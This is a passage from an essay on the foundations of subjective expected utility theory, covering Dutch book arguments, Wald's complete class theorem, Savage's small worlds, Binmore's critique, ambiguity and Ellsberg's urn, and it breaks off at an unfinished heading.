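If her prices were $30 and $60, the opponent would buy both tickets from her for $90, and she would owe $100 whatever the weather. In general, if she prices the two tickets at fractions *q* and *r* of the prize, the opponent can guarantee that she loses |*q* + *r* − 1| times the prize. She avoids a certain loss only if *q* + *r* = 1. Statisticians and philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

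Similar bets enforce the other rules of probability. If she prices horse 1 at $20, horse 2 at $30 and "1 or 2" at $60, the opponent sells her the combined ticket and buys the two separate ones. The payouts cancel, so she loses $10. For conditional probability, the opponent needs a bet that is called off if some condition fails. Suppose she charges $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow. She charges $60 for a second ticket, which pays $100 if tomorrow's match is cancelled but is refunded if it does not rain. A $100 ticket on "rain and cancellation" should then cost $30, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Suppose she prices it at $20.

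| | No rain | Rain, match cancelled | Rain, match played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells "rain and cancellation" for $20 | +$20 | −$80 | +$20 |
| Buys the conditional ticket for $60 | $0 | +$40 | −$60 |
| Buys a $60 ticket on rain for $30 | −$30 | +$30 | +$30 |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |

If her prices obey the rules of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices can guarantee her a loss. Each bet has an expected gain of zero by her own probabilities, so any combination of them does too, whereas a combination that lost money in every state would have a negative expected gain.

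The argument holds even without a cunning opponent. The rain ticket and the no-rain ticket together pay $100 for certain, but she has priced them at $110 in total, so she has put two different values on the same thing.

Lindley describes another version of de Finetti's argument, which has no opponent. A person states a number *x* for each event and receives a penalty of (*x* − 1)² if the event happens and *x*² if it does not. Someone who states 0.4 for rain and 0.7 for no rain gets a total penalty of 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.85 if it rains and 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 if it stays dry. Stating 0.35 and 0.65 would have reduced the total to 0.845 or 0.245. Whenever someone's numbers break the rules of probability, other numbers would give a lower total penalty whatever happens. Lindley notes that people have used such scores to train weather forecasters.

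The main objection is that both versions require her to give exactly one number for each event. In the betting game, she must buy and sell at the same price. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, describe an alternative that the statistician Cedric Smith proposed in 1961, in which a person names one price for buying and a higher one for selling. She might buy a rain ticket for up to $30, sell one for $50 or more, and do neither at prices in between. For tickets on no rain, her limits would be $50 and $70. An opponent who sells her both tickets gets at most $80, and one who buys both pays at least $120. The pair is worth exactly $100, so she gains at least $20 either way. No opponent can guarantee that she loses money, even though she has no single probability for rain.

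De Finetti and Savage replied to Smith in 1962. They agreed that no real person would accept all the bets in de Finetti's game, and said that it served to define probability for an idealized person who had thought the matter through. They also argued that a person with two prices could do worse than a person with one. Imagine 100 tickets that each pay €100 if *A* happens, at prices of €1, €2 and so on up to €100, and another 100 tickets on "not *A*" at the same prices. (Vicig and Seidenfeld put the example in euros.)

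| | Tickets on *A* | Tickets on "not *A*" | Total cost | Gain if *A* | Gain if not *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probability, 0.63 | 63 | 37 | €2,719 | €3,581 | €981 |
| Lower 0.53, upper 0.73 | 53 | 27 | €1,809 | €3,491 | €891 |

The person with two prices turned down ten tickets on *A* and ten on "not *A*" because none of them looked good on its own. But the twenty together cost €910 and are certain to pay €1,000, so she ends up €90 worse off than if she had bought them all.

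Vicig and Seidenfeld answer that she has no reason to judge each ticket separately. She can see that the twenty tickets together guarantee a profit, so she should buy them, and she may end up with the same tickets that a person with a single probability would buy. I think this answer succeeds, but it concedes that to avoid doing worse in every state than she could have, she has to make choices that are consistent with some probability.

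### Wald's theorem

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, proved a general result of this kind in the 1940s. He was studying rules for what a statistician should do after each possible result of an experiment. The simplest form of his complete class theorem applies to problems with finitely many states, where one may also choose between options at random. If no other option is better than a given option in every state, then the given option has the highest expected utility under some prior.

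For example, suppose the cook could also walk next door and swap the egg for a small one that is certainly good, in addition to her three original acts.

| Act | Utility if good | Utility if rotten | Best if the probability of a good egg is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 5 | −1 | at least 0.8 |
| Saucer | 4 | 3 | between 0.5 and 0.8 |
| Throw away | 3 | 4 | at most 0.5 |
| Swap | 3.4 | 3.4 | never |

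None of the other three acts beats the swap in both states. But if she tosses a fair coin to decide between the saucer and throwing the egg away, her expected utility is 3.5 whether the egg is good or rotten. The coin toss beats the swap in both states, so no prior makes the swap the best option.

Now picture each act as a point on a graph, with its utility if the egg is good on the horizontal axis and its utility if the egg is rotten on the vertical axis. Choosing by lot adds all the points on the lines between the acts and inside the shape that those lines enclose. The saucer is at (4, 3). Anything better in both states would lie above it and to its right, and there is nothing there. Because the shape has no dents, one can draw a straight line through the saucer's point that has every available option on or below it and the empty region above it. Such a line cannot slope upwards, so one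 can write it as

*p* · *x* + (1 − *p*) · *y* = *c*,

with *p* between 0 and 1. The left side is the expected utility of the point (*x*, *y*) when the egg has probability *p* of being good. No option lies above the line, so for that *p* none has a higher expected utility than the saucer. One can tilt the line from a slope of −1, where *p* is 0.5, to a slope of −4, where *p* is 0.8. These are the limits in the table.

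The same reasoning works for any finite number of states, and for a statistician's rules as well as for acts. A statistician who refuses to use a prior must therefore follow either a rule that is optimal under some prior or one that another rule beats whatever the truth is. In the preface to the 1972 edition of his book, Savage wrote that studying such comparisons leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities, but added that he did not mean this with mathematical finality.

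However, a prior that fits a person's choice need not be one that she holds. Wald did not think that statisticians had to believe in their priors. According to Giocoli, Wald rejected the Bayesian philosophy of probability and introduced priors in 1939 because they were "useful in deducing certain theorems". When no prior was available, he recommended minimizing the greatest expected loss.

A cook who follows a similar rule, making her worst case as good as possible, would toss a coin to choose between using the saucer and throwing the egg away. This guarantees her an expected utility of 3.5, more than any other choice guarantees. A prior of 0.5 fits her choice, but she didn't use it to decide. It wouldn't have given her a reason to prefer the coin toss either, because at 0.5 using the saucer, throwing the egg away and tossing the coin are all equally good.

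The prior that fits can also change from one problem to the next, even if she has learned nothing new about the egg. If she has no clean saucer and no helpful neighbour, her safest plan is to use the bowl with probability 1/7 and throw the egg away with probability 6/7, which gives about 3.29 in either state. Only a prior of 5/7, or about 0.71, fits this plan.

A defender of probabilities can reply that she should consider the two problems together. Suppose she has two eggs from a carton whose eggs are either all good or all rotten. She has a saucer for only the first egg, and the utilities of the two results add up. If she plays safe with each egg separately, she can expect 3.5 + 3.29 = 6.79. If she breaks the first egg into the saucer and throws the second away, she gets 4 + 3 = 7 if the eggs are good and 3 + 4 = 7 if they are rotten. No single prior fits her two cautious choices, and they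 do worse in both states than this plan, which fits any prior from 0.5 to 5/7.

I find this the most persuasive argument so far, because it needs no compulsory bets and applies to choices people really face. But the cook can find the better plan by comparing totals, without an opinion on how likely the eggs are to be good. The requirement is also very weak. A cook who breaks a foul-smelling egg straight into the bowl satisfies it, since her choice fits a prior of 0.9. To apply the requirement to all her decisions at once, she would have to treat them as one problem with a single list of states.

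### Consistency as a kind of logic

People often violate Savage's axioms, but he did not take this as a refutation, because people make mistakes in logic too. Nobody can name the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand, even though it follows from mathematical axioms they accept, and nobody concludes from this that mathematics is wrong. Savage mainly used his axioms "to police my own decisions for consistency" and, where possible, to make complicated decisions depend on simpler ones.

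Savage described an ideal person in the London lecture that opens *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962). This person never gives thirteen pence for a shilling (which was worth twelve) and never makes bets that are sure to lose. Savage said that we are not like that person but wish we were. He admitted that it is hard to say exactly what odds one would offer that fine dust covers the moon. But it is also hard to say exactly what price one would accept for one's car, and economists do not give up the concept of price for that reason.

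Lindley similarly noted that someone who does not know how to measure the distance to the moon can still believe that the distance exists. De Finetti and Savage used the example of a triangle. Someone who knows only the lengths of its longest and shortest sides can put limits on its area but not calculate it, even though the triangle has a definite area.

These comparisons seem to me to assume what they are meant to support. The moon was at some distance before anyone measured it, but a person who has never thought about the village mayor may have no probability to measure, and de Finetti himself held that there is no objective one for her to discover.

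The comparison with logic is better, but it supports some axioms more than others. Logic rules out believing both a statement and its negation, but allows having no belief about either. A similar standard for preferences would rule out cycles but let a person leave some options unranked, so it would support transitivity but not completeness. Yet the conclusion that every event has a probability depends on completeness, and some people who favor using more than one probability accept incomplete preferences for this reason.

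The axioms are also harder than logic to defend against someone who rejects them. Contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, even if someone rejects logic. But Savage imagined a person who never makes mistakes in logic and rejects the axioms because they go against her taste, and he did not see how he could really refute her. He could only tell her that circular preferences made him uncomfortable and hope that she would feel the same.

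### From "as if" to "ought"

Suppose she does feel it, and agrees that her preferences ought to satisfy the axioms. By Savage's theorem, she then ought to choose as if she had probabilities and maximized expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that it does not follow that she ought to actually have probabilities and maximize expected utility.

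In their example, a man named Jones has a glass of whisky. Drinking it has the highest expected utility given his actual beliefs and desires, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. His preferences may still satisfy every axiom, since a puritan who maximizes expected utility could have the same preferences. Jones therefore acts as if he were maximizing expected utility, even though he is not maximizing it relative to his own beliefs and desires.

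The numbers that describe a person's beliefs need not be probabilities either. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that preferences which fit a probability also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless one simply assumes that people maximize expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg give the formula

*b* = 1/(1 − *p*) − 2

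for every *p* below 1. A person whose probabilities are 0.25 for rain and 0.75 for no rain then has degrees of belief of about −0.67 and 2. One of these is negative, and they do not add up to 1. But *b* rises whenever *p* does, so it puts all events in the same order, and a person who always bets on the event with the higher *b* makes the same bets as one who goes by *p*.

The philosopher David Christensen tried to solve this problem by adding a norm that anyone more confident of *B* than of *A* should prefer a prize that depends on *B* to the same prize depending on *A*. This deals with cases like Jones's, in which a person's bets go against her beliefs. But as Meacham and Weisberg point out, someone whose degrees of belief are given by *b* also satisfies the norm. Zynda answers that *p* and *b* are two ways of representing the same state of mind, and that only the ranking of events by how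 likely the person thinks they are is real. Meacham and Weisberg object that it would then make no sense to say that someone thinks rain much more likely than snow, or that one person is more confident of rain than another person is.

Savage would probably have denied that there was a gap to close. In his London lecture he said that opinion, when analysed, amounts to the odds one would offer. If a person's probabilities are by definition whatever fits her choices, Jones has the puritan's probabilities and utilities, and there is no further question about his beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this makes the norm of maximizing expected utility empty. Anyone who satisfies the axioms follows the norm by definition, and anyone who violates them has no probabilities or utilities in this sense, so the norm gives her no guidance.

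A weaker view is that people should choose as if they had probabilities, which may be all an economist needs. Meacham and Weisberg object that this only restates the premise that preferences should satisfy the axioms. I think this underrates the theorem. A cook who accepts the axioms and is unsure whether each of a dozen eggs is good or bad can assign probabilities to the 4,096 states and calculate, instead of checking her preferences between acts one pair at a time. This is a good reason to use probabilities once she has accepted the axioms, but not a reason to accept them.

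## The view that the theory holds only in small worlds

A computer can easily list the 4,096 states the cook faces with a dozen eggs, but no computer could list every state covering her career, her health and the weather for the rest of her life. Some writers conclude that subjective expected utility theory applies only to problems narrow enough for a person to review every contingency in advance, and they cite Savage himself as their authority.

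### Two proverbs

Savage introduced the problem with two proverbs. "Look before you leap" recommends planning ahead, and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" recommends leaving some decisions for later. His theory follows the first, since it treats a whole chain of decisions as one act chosen at the start. Taken to its logical extreme, it would require a person to consider every possible policy for the rest of her life, down to the smallest detail, and choose one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because no one could come close to doing it. He added that people cannot even plan a picnic or play chess this way, even if they consider as few states and acts as they reasonably can.

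Savage called the principle "preposterous if carried to extremes" but still considered it the proper subject for the rest of his book. People who deal with problems as they arise also plan ahead, but on a smaller scale. They pick one fairly simple problem, ignore nearly everything else, and consider their options within it before acting. Savage called such a simplified problem a small world. He had no criteria for choosing one and doubted that anyone could state complete rules. He thought the choice took judgment and experience, which everyone has, and that in practice people largely agree.

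### A small world inside the grand world

Later in the book, Savage tried to say what makes a small world satisfactory. He compared it, "tongue in cheek", with a grand world in which a person's only decision is how to live.

In Savage's example, a man can spend $1,000 on a sedan, spend it on a convertible, or keep the money. How good each option is depends on what happens later, although the choice looks like one between three certain things. The convertible is fragile and will be worth having only if he gets the long holiday in the sun that he hopes for. He would regret buying either car if illness in the family left him short of money, and he would be glad of either if prices soared. Having the convertible is therefore a consequence in the small world but an act with uncertain results in the grand world. Savage doubted that anyone could describe a consequence so fully that no uncertainty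 remained. *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models* (Modica, 1991) quotes a letter in which Savage told the economist Robert Aumann that an ultimate analysis "might seem desirable, but probably it does not exist".

The states of a small world are coarse too. Each is an event in the grand world, and together they form a partition, so exactly one of them happens. The state "the summer is sunny", for example, includes every way the man's life could go in a sunny summer.

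A small world can still give the right answer if the value of each consequence averages over whatever the person has left out. With a 0.7 probability of a good egg, the saucer came out ahead in the cook's first table only because the −1 for "bowl, rotten" left out the chance that a rotten egg would do no harm. If she had entered 1.5, the average of 4 and −1, the bowl's expected utility would have been 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 3.95, the same as in the larger table. But to get 1.5 she would have needed either the finer analysis or a good sense of how omelets turn out.

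### When the probabilities disagree

A small world can produce the wrong probabilities even with the right averages. Suppose a woman thinks a sunny summer and a wet one are equally likely. Winning a convertible would be worth 9 to her if the summer is sunny and 3 if it is wet, so it is worth 6 on average. Winning nothing is worth 0. Her small world contains the weather, these two prizes and a drum of numbered lottery tickets.

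A ticket that wins the convertible if the summer is sunny is worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 to her. A ticket that wins it with probability *q*, decided by a number drawn from the drum, is worth 6*q*. The two are equally good when *q* is 0.75. Savage's method of measuring probabilities by bets therefore gives her a probability of 0.75 for a sunny summer, although she believes it is 0.5.

In general, let *P* be the grand-world probability, *Q* the small-world probability, and *D* the difference in value between the better prize and the worse one. Savage showed that

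*Q*(*B*) = *P*(*B*) · E(*D* | *B*) / E(*D*),

where E(*D*) is the average difference and E(*D* | *B*) is the average difference if event *B* happens. For the sunny summer this is 0.5 × 9/6 = 0.75. *Q* and *P* agree on every event only if the better prize has the same average advantage whichever event happens.

| Ticket for the convertible | Value in the grand world | Value in the small world |
|---|---|---|
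| Wins if sunny | 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 | 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 |
| Wins if wet | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 |
| Wins either way | 6 | 6 |

The wrong probability does no harm if she uses it only to choose between these tickets, because the errors cancel. Savage proved that when a small world satisfies his axioms, its utilities match the grand world's, even if its probabilities don't. But using the 0.75 for anything else could harm her. In a cash bet, for example, she would pay up to $75 for a ticket that pays $100 in a sunny summer, even though it is worth only $50 to her.

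The health insurance example had the same problem, because choices revealed only the product of probability and value. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), Savage told Aumann that his discussion of small worlds reflected his awareness of this problem.

A third prize may reveal the mistake. Suppose the woman can also win a sum of cash that is worth 2 to her whatever the weather. If the prize is cash, she is indifferent between betting on sun and betting on rain, but if it is the convertible, she would rather bet on sun. This violates P4, so she has a reason to recheck how she set up the problem. But if the value of every prize changes with the weather in the same proportion, she satisfies all the axioms and gets no such warning. Savage's mathematical example was of this kind.

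Savage thought that people were unlikely to be fooled in this way. When numbers are drawn from a drum, for example, the result normally affects people's lives only through the prizes, so the probabilities agree. But he could find no general test that did not take the grand world "much too seriously", and he called this "ground for caution". *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) goes further, arguing that Savage's axioms show that maximizing expected utility is rational when one has modelled every uncertainty explicitly, but do not by themselves show that it is best in a small world.

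### Doing without the grand world

Modica thinks that small decisions do not quite reproduce the grand one and that theorists should study them as they are. Even after listing the states as well as she can, a person suspects that she has missed something. She may therefore prefer getting a prize outright to an act that leads to the prize in every state on her list. She may also prefer an act that leads to a disaster in every listed state to the disaster itself, because something she has not thought of might save her.

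In Modica's theory, let *v* be the value of a consequence itself, *m* the level at which her suspicion makes no difference, and α a number between 0 and 1. The act that leads to the consequence in every listed state is then worth

*m* + α(*v* − *m*).

If *m* is 0 and α is 0.8, an act that seems certain to bring a prize worth 10 has a value of 8, and one that seems certain to bring a disaster worth −10 has a value of −8. The more she trusts her list, the closer α is to 1. Savage's theory in effect sets α to 1, since it treats a consequence and the act that always leads to it as the same thing.

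*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) recommends enlarging small worlds over time and accepting that further thought can change a decision, as it did for the cook. Someone who reasons this way might agree to one bet and later, after more thought, favour another that, combined with the first, would guarantee her a loss. The paper treats this as harmless, because nobody who remembers the first bet would accept the second.

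### Binmore's argument

Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, defines a small world as one where you can always look before you leap, meaning that you can plan for every contingency before you act. In a large world, you cannot plan for some contingencies until they arise. In later work he compares Savage's axioms to Euclid's. The angles of a triangle drawn in a field add up to 180 degrees, as they should in Euclid's geometry. But a triangle that runs from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way round it and back to the pole has three right angles. Binmore thinks that economists who apply Savage's theory everywhere make the same mistake as someone who surveys the whole earth as if it were flat.

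His argument starts from the fact that the axioms require consistency but not accuracy. Physicists, for example, know that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other where they overlap. They would like to remove the contradiction, but meanwhile they keep both theories because each predicts accurately in its own domain. *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025) similarly argues that a statistician could choose a prior simply because the resulting method performs well, since Savage's argument does not imply that the weights a person puts on the states express her beliefs about the world.

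Binmore thinks consistency is valuable when it results from careful thought. In Paris, the French economist Maurice Allais gave Savage some choices between gambles, and Savage's answers violated his own axioms. Savage then revised his answers until they were consistent. Binmore interprets Savage as saying that a person should treat all her beliefs this way. She should imagine every piece of evidence she might receive, ask what she would then believe, and adjust her answers until they fit together.

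Suppose Alice wants to know whether there is oil under a field. A survey will come out positive or negative, and she thinks the two results are equally likely. Her gut feeling is that the probability of oil is 0.5 now, and that it would be 0.9 after a positive result and 0.4 after a negative one. These numbers are inconsistent, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65, not 0.5. If she is most confident in her judgments about the survey, she can raise the 0.5 to 0.65. If she is most confident in the 0.5, she can lower the other two numbers to 0.7 and 0.3. Both solutions are consistent, but if nine in ten fields with a positive survey have oil, and four in ten with a negative one do, only the first is accurate.

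Suppose Alice chooses the first solution, so that her prior is 0.65. If the survey is positive, she uses Bayes' rule to update to 0.9. She learns nothing new from the rule, because she got the 0.65 by deciding in advance that she would believe 0.9 after a positive result. Binmore therefore calls Bayes' rule a mere "book-keeping tool", which saves her from remembering what she decided about each possible result.

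Economists usually describe the process in the opposite order. Alice starts with a prior and uses Bayes' rule to derive all her later beliefs from it. Some theorists tell her to choose the prior by imagining that she is completely ignorant and giving every state the same probability. Binmore asks how she can be so certain of the list of states when she supposedly knows nothing about how likely any of them is.

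Alice had only two survey results to consider. Twenty yes-or-no pieces of evidence would give her more than a million combinations (2²⁰), even if she knew what the twenty questions would be. A scientist does not know what questions her successors will ask. She can look closely at the developments she thinks likely, but she must neglect many others. If a neglected development occurs, as with the credit crunch of 2007–2008, Binmore thinks she would be foolish not to think again. She may then change her mind in ways that Bayes' rule does not allow.

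Suppose that event *E* is more likely than event *F*, and both are part of a larger event *B*. If one learns that *B* has happened, Bayes' rule divides both probabilities by P(*B*), so *E* is still more likely than *F*. Binmore agrees that it would be irrational to reverse this order after a complete review of the possible evidence, but he thinks it may be reasonable without such a review.

For example, a detective thinks the butler is more likely than the gardener to be the murderer, and then learns that the cook is innocent. Under Bayes' rule, she should still suspect the butler more. But the cook's alibi is that she left through the garden gate, and the detective realizes for the first time that the gate was unlocked. She may now reasonably suspect the gardener more than the butler.

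A defender of Bayes' rule could reply that she should take into account both things she has learned, that the cook is innocent and that the gate was unlocked. She could do that if her list had included the possibility that the gate was unlocked, with a probability for each suspect in that case. But that possibility had never occurred to her, so she can't work out what to think about it from her earlier probabilities.

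This is a good argument against treating Bayes' rule as the whole of rational learning, but a weaker one against having probabilities at all. The detective could have had consistent probabilities for the three suspects before she heard about the gate, and she can have different ones afterwards. De Finetti's betting argument requires only that the prices she names at any one time be consistent with each other. Binmore could reply that such consistency is worth little if she achieved it by adjusting guesses she had not thought through.

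The difficulty also affects decision rules that don't use probabilities. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes the states in decision theory as a list of "known unknowns", which leaves out possibilities that nobody has conceived of. A cook who chooses the option with the best worst case, without using probabilities, still considers only the cases on her list.

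### Where Binmore draws the line

The publisher's description of Binmore's *Rational Decisions* (2009) calls the theory inappropriate for "the large worlds of scientific discovery and macroeconomic enterprise". Binmore does not object to statisticians using a prior on the grounds that similar priors have worked well in similar problems. By 2017 he also did not object to using the theory for games, which he counted as small worlds "almost by definition". In their *Comment on 'Making Decisions in Large Worlds' by Ken Binmore* (2007), Le Lec and Leroux had understood him to deny that the theory could provide a general foundation for game theory. These positions are compatible, since a theory can be useful for analysing games without explaining why players should follow it.

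Small worlds are hard to distinguish exactly from large ones. Bloch (2007), in another comment on Binmore's paper, observes that Savage's distinction is hardly formal or precise. Binmore proposes a way of dealing with some large worlds in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (2016), but he admits that it is unclear how complex or surprising a world could be before Savage would have stopped calling it small.

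Binmore's 2017 remark and his 2007 definition classify chess differently. Chess is a small world under the remark, because it is a game, but a large world under the definition, because no player can examine every line of play before she moves. Savage himself used chess as an example of something people cannot plan completely. The rules determine every possible position, but a player lacks the time and computing power to examine them all. Newton's case is different, because computing power would not have given him the idea of a photon.

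### What Savage called ridiculous

According to Binmore, Savage thought that using the theory outside a small world would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous". Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?*, read Savage similarly. They contrast working out which soup can uses the least tin with designing a flight control system for an aircraft, and say that Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to treat the second kind of problem like the first. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), which discusses decisions people make with the help of AI, shortens the quotation to "ridiculous" and states that expected utility theory applies only to small-world problems.

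Savage, however, used those words about planning a whole life in every detail, and he went on to defend the principle behind such planning. Binmore also takes the words to refer to the process of adjusting one's beliefs until they are consistent, which Savage does not mention in that passage. For that process, Binmore quotes a 1957 description of Savage's views by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

Binmore is right that, for Savage, anyone who uses the theory in practice has to apply it to a small world. But Savage assumed that the axioms also hold in the grand world, and he judged a small world by how well it agrees with the grand one. Binmore thinks the theory is sound in small worlds but has no foundation beyond them. He therefore cannot rely on Savage's authority for this view, though most of his argument holds up without it.

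### Expected utility as an argument by analogy

Savage could not say how to choose a small world. Shafer's explanation, in *Savage Revisited* (1986), is that people construct their small worlds, and the probabilities and preferences they use in them, rather than discover them. On his view, an expected utility analysis is an argument by analogy that compares the person's problem with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy may or may not be convincing, and sometimes a different kind of argument is better.

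On this view, an insurer setting a fire insurance premium for a house can reasonably compare the problem to a game of chance, because records of similar houses serve much like the known odds of a roulette wheel. A man deciding whether to marry can also write down states, probabilities and utilities, but he may learn more from thinking about his parents' marriage. Shafer adds that Savage cannot dismiss the evidence that people violate his axioms, because his argument relies on assumptions that this evidence refutes.

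Shafer's view gives little guidance when two people construct different small worlds for the same problem and reach opposite conclusions. Savage could at least say that one of the small worlds is closer to the grand world, even if nobody can check which.

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King brought this criticism to a wider public in their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They blame the failures of macroeconomic models on wars, recessions, new technologies and events that nobody has imagined, and complain that economists have applied the theory far beyond the small worlds it was meant for. They suggest that decision makers first ask "What is going on here?", and they rely heavily on narratives to answer that question.

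Savage's son Sam, a specialist in modelling uncertainty, wrote a reply, *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). He accepts that his father's approach finds the best choice only in small worlds, where one can list every situation one might face and its probability. But he thinks that small worlds teach people things they need in large ones. Someone who wants to build an airliner will learn more from a paper aeroplane that flies than from a handsome plastic-block model that doesn't. An accountant has to watch for fraud, which arithmetic does not cover, but still needs to know that 1 + 1 = 2. He worries that readers will take the book as permission to tell stories about their problems instead of analysing them.

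The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Sam Savage agrees that nobody can build a complete model of an economy, and recommends combining many small models built by different people. His examples show that a person should understand probability before facing a large world, but not that she should have a probability for everything in it.

### The cost of thinking

It also takes effort for a person to work out what her own beliefs imply. In 1967 Savage gave the example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. His theory requires her to act on everything that follows logically from what she knows, so she would have to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than she could win.

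Suppose she can choose between a bet that pays $10 if the digit is 7 and one that pays $10 if it is anything else. If she does not calculate the digit and treats all ten as equally likely, the second bet is worth $9 to her. Calculating first would guarantee her $10, so the calculation is worth only $1. If it would take an afternoon, she should take the second bet without calculating. But Savage's theory does not allow this reasoning. The digit is the same in every logically possible state, so each possible value must have probability 0 or 1. The calculation would tell someone with those probabilities nothing new, so it would have no value to her.

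In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested that something should count as possible for a person as long as she doesn't know that it is false, even if logic rules it out. So before she calculates the digit, it is possible for her that it is 7 and possible that it is 3. Calculating, like using the cook's saucer, takes effort but lets her find something out.

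This makes the theory fit people's limits better, but it leaves a regress. To decide whether to calculate, a person has to think about how long calculating would take and how much she might gain from it, and that thinking also takes time. Savage suspected that any theory that included the time and effort of thinking would run into paradox, though he could not prove it.

A common reply is that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can reach it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a reading of the theory on which expected utility is an ideal that real people should perhaps aspire to. Nobody can play perfect chess, but the idea of perfect play still explains why missing a forced checkmate is a mistake. Similarly, a person who notices that her prices for bets on rain and on no rain guarantee her a loss has a good reason to change them.

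But getting closer to an ideal in one respect can make things worse in another. If Alice had lowered her 0.9 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3, she would have become more consistent but less accurate. A limited person also cannot learn from the ideal how to use her time. A perfect chess player has already examined every line of play, so an ordinary player with ten minutes left cannot learn from her which of two promising moves to examine first.

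## The view that missing evidence calls for more than one probability

A person can have a short and complete list of states and still have no evidence about which of them is true. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) gives the example of a university talk titled "Cydophines and Abordites". Someone who has not heard the talk does not know whether the words refer to enzymes, grammatical structures in an ancient language or objects in algebra. Either all cydophines are abordites or they are not, so there are only two states. Savage's axioms still require her to assign a probability to each.

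She might choose one half, since she has no reason to favour either answer. But she could also distinguish four possibilities, that cydophines are a kind of abordite, that abordites are a kind of cydophine, that the two have nothing in common, or that they partly overlap. If she treats these as equally likely, her probability that all cydophines are abordites is one quarter. Nothing she knows favours one division over the other. Lindley's reply about the village mayor, that understanding a quantity already means knowing something about it, does not help someone who doesn't understand the question. Gilboa and his co-authors accept that she could pick any number without contradicting herself, but they think it would be irrational to pick one arbitrarily and insist that it is her probability.

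### Arbitrary numbers and serious decisions

Nobody has to bet on cydophines, but a public health official may have to decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine prevents deaths from a virus but can itself cause deaths, and nobody knows the exact chances. Because there are so many newborns, some will probably die whatever she decides, and she will have to face their parents.

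Suppose the virus would kill 10 babies in a million, and the vaccine would prevent all of these deaths but kill either 2 in a million or 30. If *p* is the official's probability for the higher figure, she should expect 2 + 28*p* deaths per million with the vaccine, which is fewer than 10 if *p* is below about 0.29. She will therefore vaccinate if she assumes *p* is 0.2 but not if she assumes it is 0.4. If she has no more reason to believe one number than the other, she cannot justify her decision to the parents with her calculation.

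She does have to decide, but Gilboa and colleagues do not think this justifies an arbitrary probability. She can instead follow a default, such as the usual medical practice, unless she has a good reason to depart from it, or adopt a cautious rule, such as making the worst case as good as possible. They admit that both have drawbacks. Following defaults allows status quo bias, and the cautious rule violates P2. They think a decision may have no perfectly rational answer, just as a moral dilemma may have no perfectly moral one.

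In *Rationality of Belief* (2004), Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler make a related point with two coins. A person has tossed her own coin 1,000 times and seen 500 heads. A stranger then hands her a coin she knows nothing about. Symmetry suggests a probability of one half for heads with either coin, but she has evidence for that probability only with her own.

A defender of single probabilities can answer that the difference appears when she learns more. Suppose she starts by treating every possible bias of each coin as equally likely. If both coins now land heads ten times in a row, her probability of heads on the next toss rises to about 0.92 for the stranger's coin, but only to about 0.505 for her own. But this answer relies on a prior over the biases, and she has no more evidence for that prior than she had for the original one half. Gilboa and colleagues think equal probabilities are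 convincing only when something like the physical symmetry of a coin or a roulette wheel supports them. A Martian who knows nothing about wars on Earth has no such reason to think war is as likely as peace.

They conclude that Savage's axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for rational belief. They describe a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he applies Bayes' rule and concludes that his professors are not clever enough to recognize his ideas. The axioms are not sufficient because he may satisfy all of them and still be deluded. The axioms are not necessary because a person who admits that she lacks the evidence for a probability may be more rational than one who makes a number up.

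### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described a bet in which people know only some of the chances. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Before someone draws a ball, a person can choose between tickets that pay as follows.

| Ticket | Red ball | Blue ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
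| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Blue | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Not red | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Not blue | $100 | $0 | $100 |

Many people prefer Red to Blue and Not red to Not blue. They know that 30 balls win with Red and 60 with Not red, but the number of blue balls could be anything from 0 to 60. Ellsberg used the term "ambiguity" for this kind of uncertainty, for which no single probability seems warranted.

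Let *r*, *b* and *y* be a person's probabilities for the three colours, and suppose she always prefers a higher chance of winning the same prize.

- She prefers Red to Blue, so *r* > *b*.
- She prefers Not red to Not blue, so *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*.
- Subtracting *y* from both sides of the second line gives *b* > *r*, which contradicts the first.

No probabilities fit both choices, however much she values $100. The choices also violate P2. Red and Blue both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. If both paid $100 in that case instead, Red would become Not blue, and Blue would become Not red. Under P2, this change cannot affect her preference, so if she prefers Red to Blue, she must also prefer Not blue to Not red.

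### What Savage wrote in private

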